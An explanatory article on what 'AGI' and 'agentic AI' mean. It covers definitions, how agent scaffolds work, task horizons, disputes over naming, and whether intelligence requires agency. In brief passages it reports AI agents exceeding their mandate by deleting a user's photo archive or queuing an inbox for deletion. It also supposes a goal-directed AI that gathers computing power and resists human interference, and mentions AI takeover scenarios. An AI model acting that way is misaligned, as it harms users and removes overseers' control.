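# Agentic AI and AGI as names for long-horizon autonomous capability, and what agency means for AI systems

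## What do "AGI", "agentic AI" and "long-horizon" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Agentic AI refers to AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions, using tools and adjusting to the results. People now use both names for programs that can write a complete piece of software, or plan and book a holiday, with little supervision. These programs are built around a large language model, which is a statistical model that produces text. "AGI" describes how much such a system can do and how well, while "agentic" describes how it works. "Long-horizon" can refer either to the length of a task or to how far ahead a system looks.

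### Artificial general intelligence

For most of its history, AI research produced systems that each did one thing, such as translating, playing a game or predicting the shape of proteins. Researchers call these systems narrow AI. According to IEEE's reference page *Artificial general intelligence*, AGI differs from narrow AI in that its competence carries over from one domain to another without new training for each.

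Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. The phrase reached AI researchers separately. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel avoided the existing term "strong AI" for two reasons. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the builders of systems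 like Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" as John Searle's name for the thesis that, roughly, a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Many definitions have followed. OpenAI has published two, one in its 2018 Charter and the other on a web page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, offers another. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), draws on human intelligence testing. Anthony Aguirre, who argues against building AGI at all, gives a demanding definition in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). These definitions differ on autonomy, meaning whether the system must be able to work without human instruction, approval or correction.

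| Source | What makes a system AGI | Autonomy required? |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it | "self-understanding and autonomous self-control", plus solving varied problems and learning new ones | Yes |
| OpenAI, Charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Roughly all human intellectual tasks, at expert level or beyond, with no need of help or oversight | Yes |
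| OpenAI, web page | "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" | Not mentioned |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | At least the median skilled adult's performance on most cognitive tasks | No, graded separately |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Not mentioned |

OpenAI appears on both sides of the division. According to a report by The Information, cited in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, the company's contract with Microsoft used a third criterion, tying AGI to systems able to earn $100 billion in profits. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), keeps AGI in the mission statement but does not define it.

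Morris and colleagues deliberately left autonomy out of their definition of AGI. After reviewing nine earlier formulations, they concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works internally, and that a system need not be in use to qualify. They treat how much independence people give it as a separate choice, with its own scale. Hendrycks and colleagues divide human cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57 per cent. Their list includes planning as a component of reasoning, but doesn't include working unsupervised.

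An AGI definition is hard to apply if it doesn't specify whether autonomy is required. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, grades definitions partly on whether a judge could tell from the text if work done on request counts. A definition that explicitly accepts such work passes this test as well as one that requires autonomy. Aguilera Briones gives OpenAI's Charter only a middling mark because its position on autonomy is supposedly implied rather than stated. This is hard to reconcile with the Charter's definition, which begins with the words "highly autonomous". A better criticism is that "highly" doesn't specify how much autonomy is required, and "autonomous" could mean either working without supervision or choosing one's own goals.

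The word "intelligence" can also imply goals. According to jasmi.news, Legg and Marcus Hutter characterised intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On that view, anything with general intelligence pursues goals, but the definition doesn't cover who sets them or who monitors the agent.

Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or be imminent, with the release of its Astra model on 3 September 2026. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties, which is one reason some people prefer a different term.

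### Agentic

The adjective "agentic" began in psychology. According to Harmeet Kaur's CNN article *In the AI industry, 'agentic' takes on a life of its own*, the Oxford English Dictionary cites an early use from 1966, when David Bakan applied the word to the self-assertive qualities of the psyche. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) dates the first use to the social psychology of the 1970s, which the 1966 citation shows is too late. It more plausibly credits Albert Bandura's *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* (1986) with spreading the word. Bandura held that people are agentic because they act intentionally, make decisions and exercise control over their surroundings, rather than merely reacting to outside forces.

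Computer scientists were already writing about "intelligent agents" in the 1990s, and Botti complains that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for what they studied. The adjective "agentic" came into AI from other fields in the 2020s. IEEE's *Agentic AI* dates the current kind of system to 2023, when two improvements made it practical to let a language model direct a series of actions. Models had become reliable at function calling, which means writing requests in a fixed format that other software can carry out. Their context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once, had also grown.

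The noun "agent" can mean someone who acts or someone who acts for somebody else. In Kaur's example from baseball, a free agent may sign with any team that will have him, while the agent who represents him has to negotiate according to his wishes. More agency means more independence in the first sense, but in the second the agent is bound by the purposes of the person being represented, called the principal. Economists call a conflict between the two parties' priorities the principal-agent problem.

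Products sold as AI agents involve both senses. A customer wants to delegate a job to something that can do it alone. The economist John Horton told Kaur that such systems also take on tasks that no one gave them. Some AI agents with permission to tidy up a user's computer have deleted a photo archive or queued a whole inbox for deletion.

### How a language-model agent runs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make it do anything else, engineers put it inside a scaffold, also called a harness: ordinary software that turns the model's outputs into actions. Suppose that the job is to repair a faulty program. Then the process goes like this:

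1. The scaffold sends the model the user's goal, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model produces text that proposes an action, for instance a command to run the program's tests.
3. The scaffold checks the command against its permissions and executes it.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record. Here it might be an error message that points to line 40 of a certain file.
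5. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model's output declares the job finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

On the second pass the model might output a request to read the file, on the third a change to line 40, and on the fourth a command to rerun the tests. If they still fail, the new error message goes into the record, and the model can use it in its next proposal. An ordinary chat model also bases its text on what came before, but it stops after one reply. In the loop, the model's output changes something outside the model, and that change comes back as input. IEEE therefore calls the difference behavioural rather than architectural.

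IEEE lists three capabilities that accompany the loop. Planning splits the goal into ordered subtasks and revises them as results come in. Tool use connects the model to resources such as search engines and databases. Memory includes a record of the current job and a store that persists between sessions, from which the scaffold retrieves items that look relevant. Larger systems use several agents, one of which divides the work among others that have narrower instructions and fewer permissions.

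The model proposes the next action. The scaffold determines which actions are possible, how long the loop runs, what carries over from earlier sessions and whether a person has to approve a step. Without the tools and the loop, the same model just answers questions.

This makes the model hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues point out that the intelligence we attribute to it will depend on the harness around it, as though a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the system as a whole, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the components may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to what the deployed system does. But they acknowledge that testing the whole system can undermine a test. If a test is meant to measure how well a system remembers historical events, and the system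 can search the internet, the test measures only how well it searches.

### Generality, goal-directedness, autonomy and the two horizons

Generality is the breadth of tasks and environments that a system can handle, as distinct from how well it performs. Musser's example of a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Breadth and performance are hard to separate completely, because measuring breadth requires deciding what counts as handling a task. Morris and colleagues therefore count only the tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Their scale has two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), prefer five levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that a yes-or-no property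 is too coarse. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence can be completely general, since each will be better at some problems than at others. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that even human cognition is general in any meaningful way.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its tendency to bring about some outcome, even when circumstances change. A navigation app is more goal-directed than a printed list of directions to the same address. If the driver misses a turn, the app computes a new route to the address. The printed list doesn't change, so following the remaining directions no longer gets the driver there.

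Autonomy is how far a system operates without human instruction, approval or correction. The same coding assistant can stop for permission before every command or run overnight without asking, depending on a setting. So autonomy depends partly on how people set a system up. Morris and colleagues distinguish six levels of it: no AI, AI as a tool, as a consultant, as a collaborator, as an expert, and as a fully autonomous agent. A phone app that translates a street sign is at the tool level, because the person controls the task and the app does a small part of it. Their use of "agent" for the top level matches common usage, but the sociologist Ann Mische, whom Kaur interviewed, thinks it is a mistake to equate agency with autonomy, even in people.

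A system's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If a system succeeds at half of the programming tasks that take an experienced programmer four hours, and at fewer than half of the longer ones, its task horizon at 50 per cent is four hours. The horizon would be the same if the system took ten minutes over each task, because it is based on the person's time. At a required success rate of 80 per cent, the horizon would normally be shorter.

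A system's planning horizon is how far into the future it evaluates the consequences of its present choice. A program that sets how much water a dam releases today by comparing the reservoir's likely levels over the next twelve months has a planning horizon of a year, even though an engineer with the same figures might make the decision in an hour. A long task may need hardly any planning ahead. Copying out a thousand handwritten letters would keep a clerk busy for weeks, but she would only need to think about the line she was copying.

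Some work is long in both ways. One of the nine formulations that Morris and colleagues discuss is Mustafa Suleyman's test, in which an AI system has several months to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. A bad purchase in the first week leaves fewer options in the tenth.

The two horizons could plausibly rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues describe planning as devising a sequence of actions towards a goal, and Burnell and colleagues think a system unable to plan would probably struggle with long, multi-step tasks, though they add that empirical work has yet to demonstrate connections of this kind. Writers use "long-horizon" for either property, often without saying which.

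### A thermostat, a chess engine, a chatbot and a coding agent

Arguments about agency are easier to judge with definite cases in view, and four systems of very different complexity cover much of the ground.

Botti uses a thermostat to illustrate the cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting in its simplest form. The thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a set point that somebody has chosen, and turns the heater on when the reading is too low and off when it is high enough. A basic thermostat keeps no record of past temperatures and can affect only the heater.

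A chess engine such as Stockfish receives a position and returns a move. It searches through sequences of moves and replies, often many moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well. Morris and colleagues put Stockfish in the highest class of narrow AI, above every human player, but it only plays chess and stops when the game ends.

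The chatbot is a language model that only answers questions. It has no tools, no loop and no memory of earlier conversations. A user can ask it about tax law, or for a poem, or for detailed instructions on repairing a program, but she has to carry out the repair herself.

At nine in the morning, an engineer tells the coding agent to move an application to a new database and leave all the tests passing, then does not look at the work until nine the next morning. The scaffold gives the agent access to the code, a command line, the tests and a file for notes, and requires no approval for any step. The loop runs several hundred times. Tests fail, the agent revises the plan in its notes file, and around midday it drops its first approach and starts a second. In this example, the agent and the chatbot use the same language model, with the same training and parameters, so they differ only in their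 scaffolds and in what people have asked them to do.

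## Why do some people prefer to speak of agentic AI?

A coding agent that works through the night on a database is plainly agentic, while people could argue for a long time about whether it is AGI. Even so, no prominent writer on AI appears to have proposed simply replacing "AGI" with "agentic AI". The preference for "agentic" draws on several claims that people often conflate. One is that agents capable of long tasks already are AGI, and another is that AGI will come from systems of many agents. Some people who worry about AI risk want to keep "AGI" but add a word to specify systems with goals. Others would replace "AGI" with specific milestones rather than with "agentic".

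### Agents as AGI, or as a way to get there

The boldest claim comes from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, whose January 2026 essay *2026* calls long-horizon agents "functionally AGI". Sequoia defines AGI as the ability to figure things out, which it says requires knowledge, the ability to reason over it, and the ability to try something, look at the result and try again. In its account, the knowledge came with ChatGPT in 2022, the reasoning with OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, and the iteration with coding agents around the turn of 2026.

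The essay illustrates this with a company founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches for people with the right job titles, but titles don't show who is good at the job, so it turns to recordings of conference talks. It checks which speakers have a following among developers and looks for signs that one of them might be ready to leave her job. After 31 minutes the founder has one name and a draft email.

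Sequoia admits that its authors are investors with no authority to give a technical definition. A firm that invests in technology companies also gains if founders and customers believe AGI has arrived. Sequoia points out that generally intelligent people can work alone for hours, correcting their own mistakes, and that agents can now do the same. But this ability doesn't show that a system is general, because the system might have it in only one field. The essay's first example is coding agents, and a system that could only write software would be narrow however long it could work.

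Other writers see agents as the route to AGI. The survey *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that agentic AI may be the next step toward it, but that improving and enlarging existing systems might be enough to get there. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further and calls agentic AI the "inevitable successor" to making single models ever larger.

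Liao and colleagues compare one model trained on everything with a router that passes each problem to a specialist. The single model has to use the same parameters for every task, so if the best parameters for tax law differ from the best ones for chess, training produces a compromise that is worse at each than a specialist would be. The specialists also need less data. Suppose it takes D numbers to describe a problem, but problems of any one kind vary in only d independent ways, where d is much smaller than D. Liao and colleagues assume that with N training examples, the single model's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D) and the specialists' error in proportion to N^(−1/d). If D is 20 and d is 5, the single model needs about a million times as much data (2^20) to halve its error, while the specialists need 32 times as much (2^5).

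This advantage comes mostly from an assumption. The specialists start with the correct division into kinds of task, while the single model has to learn as though no such division existed, even though its training data contain it. A large model that picked up part of the structure would close part of the gap. Liao and colleagues also accept that their routing argument covers mixture-of-experts models, which are single models with specialised parts and a built-in router. So the argument supports specialisation, which doesn't require agents. They add that there is a best number of specialists, because too few don't specialise enough and too many overload the router. But in their formula, both sources of error grow with the number of specialists, so the formula alone doesn't yield a best number above one.

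People who prefer to speak of agentic AI think that agents offer more than a mixture of experts, since agents can use tools, reason over many steps and pass work along a chain. But systems with several agents often fail in practice. Liao and colleagues blame bad design and regard most current frameworks as fixed pipelines mislabelled as agentic AI, so it is hard to see what kind of failure would count against their view.

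Liao and colleagues also define an agentic system unusually, as a network of specialised components in which information never returns to an earlier component. The formal definition doesn't include autonomy or the length of a task. The overnight coding agent fits it poorly, because it has one model and a loop that repeats hundreds of times, yet they list coding assistants as early examples. If they are right that agentic AI is the route to AGI, people will still need both names, one for the goal and one for the systems that lead to it.

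Some people want a qualifier for a different reason, which is that "AGI" can bring to mind very different systems. A program that answers questions about how to improve a city is a tool, while a program with the goal of improving the city might try to get more computing power or stop people from interfering with its plans. If one person pictures the tool when she hears "AGI" and another pictures something like a new species, they will disagree about how dangerous AGI is without disagreeing about any particular system. Adding "agentic" excludes the tool, but the word still covers an agent pursuing a goal somebody typed in that morning, which may not be the sort of goal that concerns people who worry about AGI. Whether "agentic" identifies the dangerous systems depends on what makes a system dangerous, which on one view is long-term planning.

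### Unsupervised work

Some people prefer "agentic" because it describes what changed in 2025 and 2026. Chatbots could already discuss almost any subject in 2022, but they couldn't keep working on something for hours without direction. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter into breadth and autonomy, and concludes that Astra goes further towards the autonomy part than any earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI says that Astra, given a goal, can research a topic, update records, build a website or install software largely on its own.

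Unsupervised work is also easier to observe than intelligence. An agent's log contains every action, result and human intervention. Two engineers who disagree about whether the coding agent is intelligent could read its log and agree that nobody intervened for 24 hours and that the tests now pass.

The number of hours a system works is a poor guide to its ability, though. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. A task horizon avoids this problem but has others. Autonomy is also partly a setting, so a long run without approvals may reflect the user's trust as much as the agent's competence.

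Agents also remain weak at sustained work. Sequoia Capital itself estimated in January 2026 that they could work reliably for about half an hour. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, wrote around the same time that AI agents lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. She thinks this explains why they do worse on long, open-ended projects even where they beat experts on single questions. So sustained effort describes well how agents are changing, but not how far they have come. It also doesn't make the term "AGI" redundant, because a system can work unsupervised for a long time without being able to do many kinds of work.

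### The vagueness of "AGI"

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has detailed the complaint that "AGI" is too vague. Definitions differ over whether AGI must match people or exceed them, whether physical tasks count, and whether economic value or efficient learning matters most. These differences would hardly matter if AI progressed evenly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, because a system would meet all the definitions at about the same time.

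But AI capabilities are jagged. A system can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another that people find no harder, so systems may meet the various definitions of AGI years apart. While every system fell short of every definition, "AGI" at least gave listeners a roughly correct idea of what the speaker meant, and Toner thinks many useful words, such as "justice", are no more exact. Once a system meets some definitions and not others, the word no longer gives listeners even that rough idea. One person means o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, with access to tools. Another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third means a conscious machine that works like a human brain.

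The definitions have also shifted. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the standard fell from doing anything a person can do, including making coffee, to doing what a person can do at a computer, and then to doing most of the economically valuable part of that. The article dates the phrase to the mid-twentieth century, decades before Gubrud used it, though that date fits the ambition better than the phrase. Togelius (2025), who wrote a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further than Toner. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, he argues that nobody can define the term because it is unclear what "everything" would cover in a system that can do everything.

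The reception of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 fits Toner's account closely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on the model as the point when AGI was created. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

Astra's results were very uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can carry out business workflows across several applications. The two percentages aren't on a common scale, but the contrast gives some idea of what "jagged" means.

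ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in one that let it keep its reasoning between moves. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called this meaningful progress but declined to claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed and predictable.

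Experts disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when machines mastered language, which would make Astra AGI, along with the models of 2023. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, told him that an intelligent system should learn well after reading far less than a person does, which no current model can do. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the model looked impressive but denied that success on ARC-AGI-3 proves anything about AGI. Marcus and Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and said that managing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that, by Marcus's count, Astra manages one or two.

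The Charter's standard of economically valuable work doesn't settle the matter either. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test built around real workplace tasks. Better evidence would help with some of this, but Agüera y Arcas and Bach could accept every test result and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

These arguments against "AGI" don't support "agentic", which is also vague. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review, describes agentic AI as autonomous, independent and goal-oriented. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (2025), a survey for manufacturers, follows OpenAI in treating "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It says AI agents become agentic AI once their abilities pass a "sufficiently high threshold", but doesn't specify the threshold. Chris von Csefalvay, in *What I talk about when I talk about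 agentic AI*, uses the phrase differently. He comes from epidemic modelling, where a simulation may contain millions of simple agents, and for him agentic AI has always meant large-scale self-organisation.

The overnight coding agent is agentic by the review's description but not by von Csefalvay's, and the survey doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it qualifies. Sellers make the word's meaning even less clear by applying it to products that hardly act. This confusion probably does less harm than confusion about "AGI", because few people expect the world to change on the day agentic AI arrives.

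### Milestones instead of a name

Toner thinks people use "AGI" for two purposes. Sometimes they want to predict a turning point. In that case she recommends naming the event that would bring it about, such as AI doing all AI research, which might make progress much faster, or AI becoming as adaptable as people, which might cause lasting job losses. At other times people just want to say that AI still has a long way to go. For that she suggests "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than people in most or all ways. This word is vague too, but she thinks current systems are still far enough from it that the vagueness doesn't matter.

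Cotra proposes the concept of a self-sufficient AI population, a set of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots supporting them that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into chips, construct buildings and find substitutes for materials that ran out. At the start of 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She expects many people who say we already have AGI would find this forecast absurd. She sees that as an advantage of the concept, because it reveals a disagreement about the future that the word "AGI" hides.

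Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because it bears directly on the most extreme kind of AI takeover. If AI systems killed everyone before they could maintain themselves, they would soon stop running too. The milestone would be of little use to a law firm that wants to know whether an agent can do a junior lawyer's job next year. Cotra also expects the boundary to be somewhat unclear, with a period in which AI systems do most of the work and nobody knows whether they could replace the few people still involved.

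In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI would not be a milestone, however it is defined. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which unmistakably achieved the Manhattan Project's goal and had immediate effects on the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have neither a clear arrival nor immediate effects. An AI system affects the economy only after firms have built products around it, trained their workers and reorganised themselves, which took decades with electricity and computing. People define AGI by a system's properties but care about it because of effects that those properties don't determine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that we could only tell in hindsight that a system had been AGI.

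People who prefer to speak of agentic AI readily accept that o3 is arguably AGI already. A more competent system built in the same way would be superhuman at chess, because it could download and run a chess engine. They think it would still fail badly at many real-world tasks, so calling it AGI would do little to help a business or government decide what to do.

This criticism only partly applies to Cotra's milestone, because the AI systems would already have to be running the factories and power stations. She disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how quickly that could happen. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were capable enough, because AI companies are already trying to automate their own research as fast as they can.

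Thresholds for a single ability can also matter even if a threshold for AGI doesn't. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules, which means the model can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. Business Standard reports that the company responded by limiting the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. It could do this without deciding whether Astra was AGI, which supports Toner's advice to be specific.

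Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a research goal. They agree that the word creates a false impression of consensus. They also argue that a vague goal leads to bad experiments, because researchers can present almost any result as progress towards it. In their view, deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves political and ethical choices that many definitions treat as purely technical, and people building a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. They add that money and luck can commit a field to a goal that nobody has justified, while the people who would live with the results have little say.

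Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disagreement over a word in itself, since people also argue about what privacy and fairness mean, and those arguments can reveal real differences in values. Partly for this reason, they don't expect a better definition of AGI to help much. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, whereas AGI appeals to people because it offers a single one. They also think the word has picked up too many utopian and dystopian associations for a careful definition to remove. They admit that they can't rule out an account of AGI that avoids these problems. Most of their objections would also apply to a research field that made "agentic AI" its single overarching goal.

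### How companies have used the word

Company leaders backed away from the term "AGI" in 2025 and returned to it in 2026. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but that summer he called it "not a super-useful term". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) links the wider change of mood to GPT-5, which many people saw as a small improvement when it came out in early August. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging the industry to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

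Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* describes a continuing move away from the term "AGI" in the new year. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called the term outdated, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had always disliked it.

There are several explanations for this. Gizmodo takes it as a sign that language models can't reach AGI. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that Altman wanted to avoid regulation while still building more and more powerful models. Another explanation is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which would have restricted Microsoft's access to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI, so the word could cost one company or the other money. None of these explanations has much to do with whether "agentic" is a better description. These executives also didn't settle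 on "agentic" as a replacement. OpenAI began to talk about AI capable of autonomous research, and Dario Amodei spoke of "powerful AI".

When the term "AGI" came back into use with Astra, its meaning was no clearer than before. Brockman announced the "AGI era" but let his audience decide whether it had begun with this model, the last one or the next. Marcus accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

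By then some leaders were already switching to the term "superintelligence". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, which draws on a CNBC report, describes President Trump's order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". About a month later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk made the same change in calls with investors. The heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept using "AI".

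On 20 November 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes other users who thought the comparison unfair, since a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Toner had recommended "superintelligence" because current systems were still a long way from it, but within the year people were arguing about it as they had about "AGI".

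## Do general intelligence and agency come apart, and which one carries the risk?

People who argue over whether Astra or o3 is AGI mostly disagree about how much a system has to be able to do. They could also disagree about whether it has to do anything besides answer questions. If a program that only answers questions can be generally intelligent, then general intelligence and agency are separate properties, and it makes sense to ask which one makes AI dangerous.

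### An oracle that only answers

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they look for breadth, meaning ability across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each field. They think the best models already converse like people and solve problems like experts. They don't require revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make.

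One objection they consider is that language models have no agency. In a passage reproduced in the comments below *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy website Daily Nous, they accept that the models form no independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they hold that "intelligence does not require autonomy". Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing. They suggest that people might think intelligence requires autonomy because humans happen to have both, which makes the two easy to confuse, and because autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which is a separate issue.

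Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, thinks this is much too quick. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, the oracle isn't generally intelligent, however good its answers are. Conner doesn't claim to know that general intelligence requires all this, but he complains that Chen and his co-authors give hardly any argument that it doesn't. He also accuses them of conflating "intelligence" with "general intelligence" when they discuss whether intelligence needs a body. The same mistake would weaken the oracle example. Most people would probably call an infallible oracle intelligent, but that doesn't show that its intelligence is general.

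Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and his co-authors start from a human standard, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. Story was thinking of motor control, but his point also applies to agency. Running a research project for a year is surely a cognitive task, and the oracle can't do it. Chen and his co-authors could reply that the oracle can do the cognitive part. Someone could visit it every morning, describe what happened the day before and ask what to do next. The oracle would then supply all the judgement, and the visitor would only report back and carry out its instructions. If this reply works, there isn't much difference between an oracle and an agent, which supports their claim about intelligence but weakens the hope that an oracle would be safe.

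Tim Maudlin's objection concerns how a system produces its answers, not whether it has goals. A big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could pass any test conducted through a keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin thinks this shows that accurate answers aren't enough for intelligence, even though the table might have to be larger than the visible universe. But the argument doesn't help people who think agency is the missing ingredient, because a table could also store a movement for every situation a robot might meet. The robot would then get around in the world without being any more intelligent than the table that answers questions.

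### Intelligence as success, and intelligence through acting

Some definitions build agency into intelligence from the start. Kenny Easwaran, also commenting on Daily Nous, thinks the best case for a universal kind of intelligence is Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*. Their definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments has a mathematical counterpart:

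Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action for each situation. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. But there are so many environments that an agent that collects reward in only a few gets a low score.

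By this definition only an agent can be intelligent, but an agent needs only inputs, outputs and a reward from the environment. It doesn't have to choose its own goals or begin anything unprompted. Even the oracle qualifies, with answers as its actions. It would do well in environments that reward accurate answers and badly in environments where it had to go and look for something. Legg and Hutter would therefore score the oracle above zero but below an agent that knew as much and could also act. Their disagreement with the Nature comment may only be about how much an oracle lacks.

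The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton argue in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that agency is one of the ways a system becomes intelligent, not just an extra that widens the uses of an already intelligent system. On their account, an agent acts because it expects a certain result. If something else happens, the mismatch shows that its picture of the world is wrong, and it can correct the picture. They think agency and intelligence evolved together because organisms that adjusted to the results of their own behaviour could solve more of the problems of staying alive.

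Their best example from AI is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers say that it played better as they removed human input and that it found entirely new moves.

Chen and his co-authors can accept all of this. A surgeon learns by operating, but she doesn't lose her knowledge of surgery when she retires and only gives advice. The history of language models also fits the argument poorly. In recent AI, learning by acting has produced great skill in narrow fields, as with AlphaZero in board games. Language models got their breadth mostly from text that people had written, and Chai and Railton themselves credit these models with making more general agents possible.

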